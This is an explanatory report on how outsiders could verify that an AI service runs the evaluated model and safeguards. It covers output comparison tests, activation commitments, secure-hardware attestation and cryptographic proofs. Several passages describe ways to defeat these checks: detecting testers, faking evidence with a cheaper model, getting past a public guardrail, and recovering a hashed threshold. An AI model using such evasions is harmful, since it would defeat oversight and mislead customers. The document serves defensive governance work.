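| Lets an outsider confirm that an API response comes from the evaluated system | 0 |

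Outsiders can't confirm that GPT-5's published safety scores apply to the system answering their API requests. OpenAI's system card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores. Even if it did, the version name in an API response is only OpenAI's claim, and outsiders have no public way to check which weights, system prompt and classifiers produced the answer.

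Anthropic is the only company that names a fixed version. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do, but those scores don't describe the system customers use.

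An API name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek recorded those changes in its release notes, but only two of the nine companies explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in theirs.

The same model can have different safeguards on different services. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the results of a refusal test on one may not hold for the other. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses.

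Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting services, and one of them, Replicate, comes closest to solving the problem. It identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version later. A commercial service can therefore offer fixed versions, but the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the requested version.

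One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't score the companies independently. The number of companies that document behaviour changes to existing versions is four in the text but three in the recorded score. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one. But a zero means only that outsiders can't check, and the company may still keep a complete manifest internally.

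### Which changes should companies disclose?

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A large change in benchmark results or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of stored prompts | Updated documentation |
| Component | A new classifier, system prompt, routing rule or tokeniser | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

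The component trigger is the most relevant to safeguards, but some failures wouldn't show up in a log of changed files. A Mistral update roughly halved the detection rate of Shire and Kim's frozen probe, yet such a log would list only a new checkpoint and an unchanged probe. The company would also have to report the operating point after the update to reveal the problem. The capability trigger could help too, if the company runs the safety prompts through the whole system, not just the model.

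The proposal gives only illustrative thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could tune their systems to a known set of test prompts. They suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use private ones.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice elaborates on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including documentation, monitoring and reporting of updates. According to Abraham and Bucknall, these frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or evaluate the system again. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for a substantial modification, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. Raising a probe's alarm threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 requires no training, so a rule based on training compute wouldn't cover it.

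*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, the US risk management framework and China's rules for generative AI. None requires that customers be able to verify which model processed their request. The comparison doesn't cover private agreements between developers and evaluators, which could give an evaluator access to the served configuration without giving the public any way to check it.

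Contracts can also discourage outside testing. Six of the nine companies in the scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products. Cohere bans benchmarking outright, although it has the highest percentage score when inapplicable questions are excluded. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors.

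### Comparing outputs

Without the company's help, an outsider can still send prompts and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. Apart from scaling, the test statistic is

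D = k_RR + k_AA − 2·k_RA,

where k_RR is the average count for two reference answers, k_AA for two API answers, and k_RA for one of each. If the API serves the reference model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to 0. With invented averages of 12, 14 and 10 matching tokens, D is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a D as high as 6, the API is probably serving something different.

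A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11, including Replicate's Llama 3 70B, differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A content hash can show that a package hasn't changed since an earlier test, but not that it ever matched Meta's weights.

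The test doesn't show why answers differ, and later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the power to detect quantisation in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. It also found large differences between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, so an operator could fail the test just by using different inference software.

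In principle, comparing outputs also covers the safeguards, since refusals, steering and hidden system prompts all change the text. But Gao and colleagues used prompts about encyclopedia articles, programming and everyday chat, which would rarely trigger a safety classifier, so someone checking safeguards has to send harmful or borderline prompts.

Suppose a service refuses 800 of 1,000 test prompts in March and 750 in June. If the two results are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 19, so a fall of 50 is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester still can't tell whether the model, the system prompt or a classifier caused the drop. With a closed model, the tester has no trusted copy for comparison, so they can detect changes over time but can't confirm that the March system was the one evaluated.

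A dishonest company could also recognise the tester's account and give it the evaluated system while serving something cheaper to everyone else.

### Activation commitments

If the company cooperates, it can attach evidence to each answer before anyone decides which answers to audit. The server can then no longer save its best behaviour for known testers. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this with activations:

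1. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest values in the model's final-layer activations and encodes them in 258 bytes.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass.
3. The verifier compares the largest values, allowing for rounding.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. One part of the check compares each value's exponent, which gives its approximate size, and fails the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. When the model and prompt were unchanged, running them on different graphics processors and attention code produced at most 28 mismatches. When the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. Swapping the model changed almost all 128.

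TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, but most of the changes tested were large. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small. A server could also evade detection by writing the answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the expected model over the text to produce the evidence. This would be harder to do with DiFR, which checks each choice of token.

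TOPLOC could detect a hidden system prompt, and perhaps a missing steering vector if it changed the final activations enough. It can't detect that someone switched off a separate guard or changed a probe's threshold, since neither alters the model's activations. A company could extend the method by committing to the activations at the probe's layer. A verifier with the probe's files could then recalculate the score and check whether the system should have raised an alarm.

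The verifier also needs the model's weights. Anyone can get them for an open model, but for a closed model, only an auditor the company trusts could run the check.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that can run a program and sign a statement about what it ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safeguard.

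The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings inside the protected area, then loads the private agent. When the agent answers a user, the hardware signs a hash of the guardrail program together with a hash of the prompt and answer. The user calculates the expected program hash from the public code and compares it with the signed one. The program hash also covers any threshold built into the guardrail's settings.

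In simulated attacks, verification detected every altered guardrail and every altered answer. The agent and guardrail ran 25% to 38% slower inside the protected area. The required server would cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one.

In the experiments with Llama Guard 3, the protected program called the guard through an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the weights that produced the verdict. Covering the weights would require running the guard in secure hardware too.

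*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a similar limit for attested gateways, which forward requests to model companies. The attestation covers the gateway's software image, not the model behind it. The paper also notes that attackers have broken secure enclaves, so a valid attestation isn't absolute proof.

Even a complete attestation doesn't show that a safeguard works well. On one public dataset, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe cases. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail and find ways past it, while still showing users a valid proof.

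A developer can connect the running system to an evaluation by running the evaluation in secure hardware too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that an auditor and a developer load the model, test code and test data into a protected area. The hardware signs the results, and a public registry stores them. Users can then check that they are talking to the model that passed. If the developer also loaded the probe, thresholds and guard, and the serving hardware attested to the same set, this check would cover the safeguards too.

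The prototype used 2.2 times the computing resources of ordinary inference on a standard processor and 21.7 times on a graphics processor. Newer hardware may add much less overhead. Zhou and colleagues cite tests of NVIDIA graphics processors with built-in protection, in which the overhead was below 7% for most language-model requests. But the company that runs the servers has to turn the protection on and let customers check it.

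### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can avoid reliance on secure hardware. With zkLLM, a system from 2024, the company publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The server then proves that the committed weights produced the answer. Zhou and colleagues report that each proof takes up to 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives a weaker guarantee but runs faster. The server commits to all the activations, and the verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each step, the server reveals one activation, the values that fed into it, and the relevant weights, and the verifier checks the arithmetic.

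| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | Spot checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the server | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| Time for the verifier | 2.36 seconds | 12 milliseconds |

Anchuri and colleagues measured the times themselves and took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper. Their method distinguished the base version of Llama-2-7B from the chat version. They also used an optimisation method to try to forge matching activations, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. This suggests that the attacks they tried don't work, but others might. Their formal guarantee covers only a model that behaves substantially differently, so a small change to a refusal direction might escape detection. The spot checks also reveal some weights and activations, which a company with a closed model might not accept.

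*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system that combines spot checks with secure hardware to keep the weights private. AFTune divides the model into blocks of layers. The server hashes the activations at the edges of each block while it answers normally. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and secure hardware at the provider recalculates them and returns only the result of the check.

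If a server cheats on a share f of blocks and the customer checks k of them at random, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a service cheats on 1% of blocks, 100 checks have a 63% chance of detecting it, and 300 have a 95% chance. Checks like these could enforce honest service over time, but they can't guarantee that any single answer is honest.

These systems verify the calculations inside the model. A separate guard is another language model, so the same methods could in principle apply to it, with additional computation. A linear probe would be far easier to verify. Once the serving system has pooled the activations, a probe with 4,096 weights needs only 4,096 multiplications, so proving its score should take little computation. It is harder to prove that the activations came from the right model and that the system pooled them correctly. None of these studies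 tests these proofs together.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What a successful check supports | Does it cover safeguards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model equality testing | API access and reference answers | The outputs look like the reference model's | Only if the test prompts trigger them |
| TOPLOC | The weights, the exchange and the server's evidence | The expected model processed this prompt and answer | Hidden prompts and perhaps steering, but not separate classifiers |
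| Proof-of-guardrail | The guardrail's code and the hardware platform's public key | The named program ran on this answer | Yes, for everything inside the protected area |
| zkLLM | A commitment to the weights | The committed weights produced the answer | Not as built |
| Spot checks by Anchuri and colleagues | A commitment to the weights | The server probably didn't use a very different model | Not as built |
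| AFTune | The server's hashes and secure hardware at the provider | The sampled calculations were correct | Not as built |

Only the first method works without the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found no other that a customer could use alone to check which model a service runs. Disclosure rules therefore matter even where the technical tools exist, because a company can decline to produce the evidence.

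### Can companies prove a match and keep the safeguard secret?

Companies have good reasons not to publish their safeguards in full. Someone with a guard's weights and threshold could test thousands of wordings on their own computer, leaving no trace in the company's logs, and send only one that passes. Publishing a detailed policy prompt could also help attackers find requests it doesn't cover.

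Customers can learn a lot from a version name, the date of the last change and the measured error rates, which reveal little about how to word an attack. The timing of disclosure can be sensitive, since a notice that a classifier is temporarily off would invite misuse. A fixed reporting period would let the company repair the fault before disclosing it, but the period would need to be short enough for customers to react.

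A company can also publish a hash of each secret file alongside the evaluation. An auditor who later inspects a file can use the hash to check whether it is the one evaluated. But a plain hash can give away the contents of a small file. If a file contains only a threshold between −10 and 10 with two decimal places, there are 2,001 possible values, and anyone could hash them all in under a second to find the match.

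The usual way to stop outsiders from guessing a file's contents from its hash is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. The company can then give the auditor both the file and the number in confidence. It should publish the hashes in a permanent public log so that it can't show one version of the file to the auditor and another to customers.

A hash in a log still doesn't show which file the server is using. Secure hardware could show this by reversing the arrangement in proof-of-guardrail, where the guard is public and the agent is secret. A public program in the protected area would load the secret guard, check it against the published hash, and not start if they didn't match. Users could then confirm that the evaluated guard had checked their exchange, without seeing the guard itself. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed enforcing the use of such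 filters on deployed models as an unsolved problem. Some of the necessary parts are now in commercial use. Zhou and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which combines hardware attestation with published software images.

This arrangement must also allow for emergencies. If attackers find a way past the guard, the company may need to release a new version within hours, before anyone has evaluated it fully. It could publish the new hash at once with the label "not yet evaluated" and add the test results later. Customers would know that the old safety report no longer applied, and attackers would learn only that something had changed.
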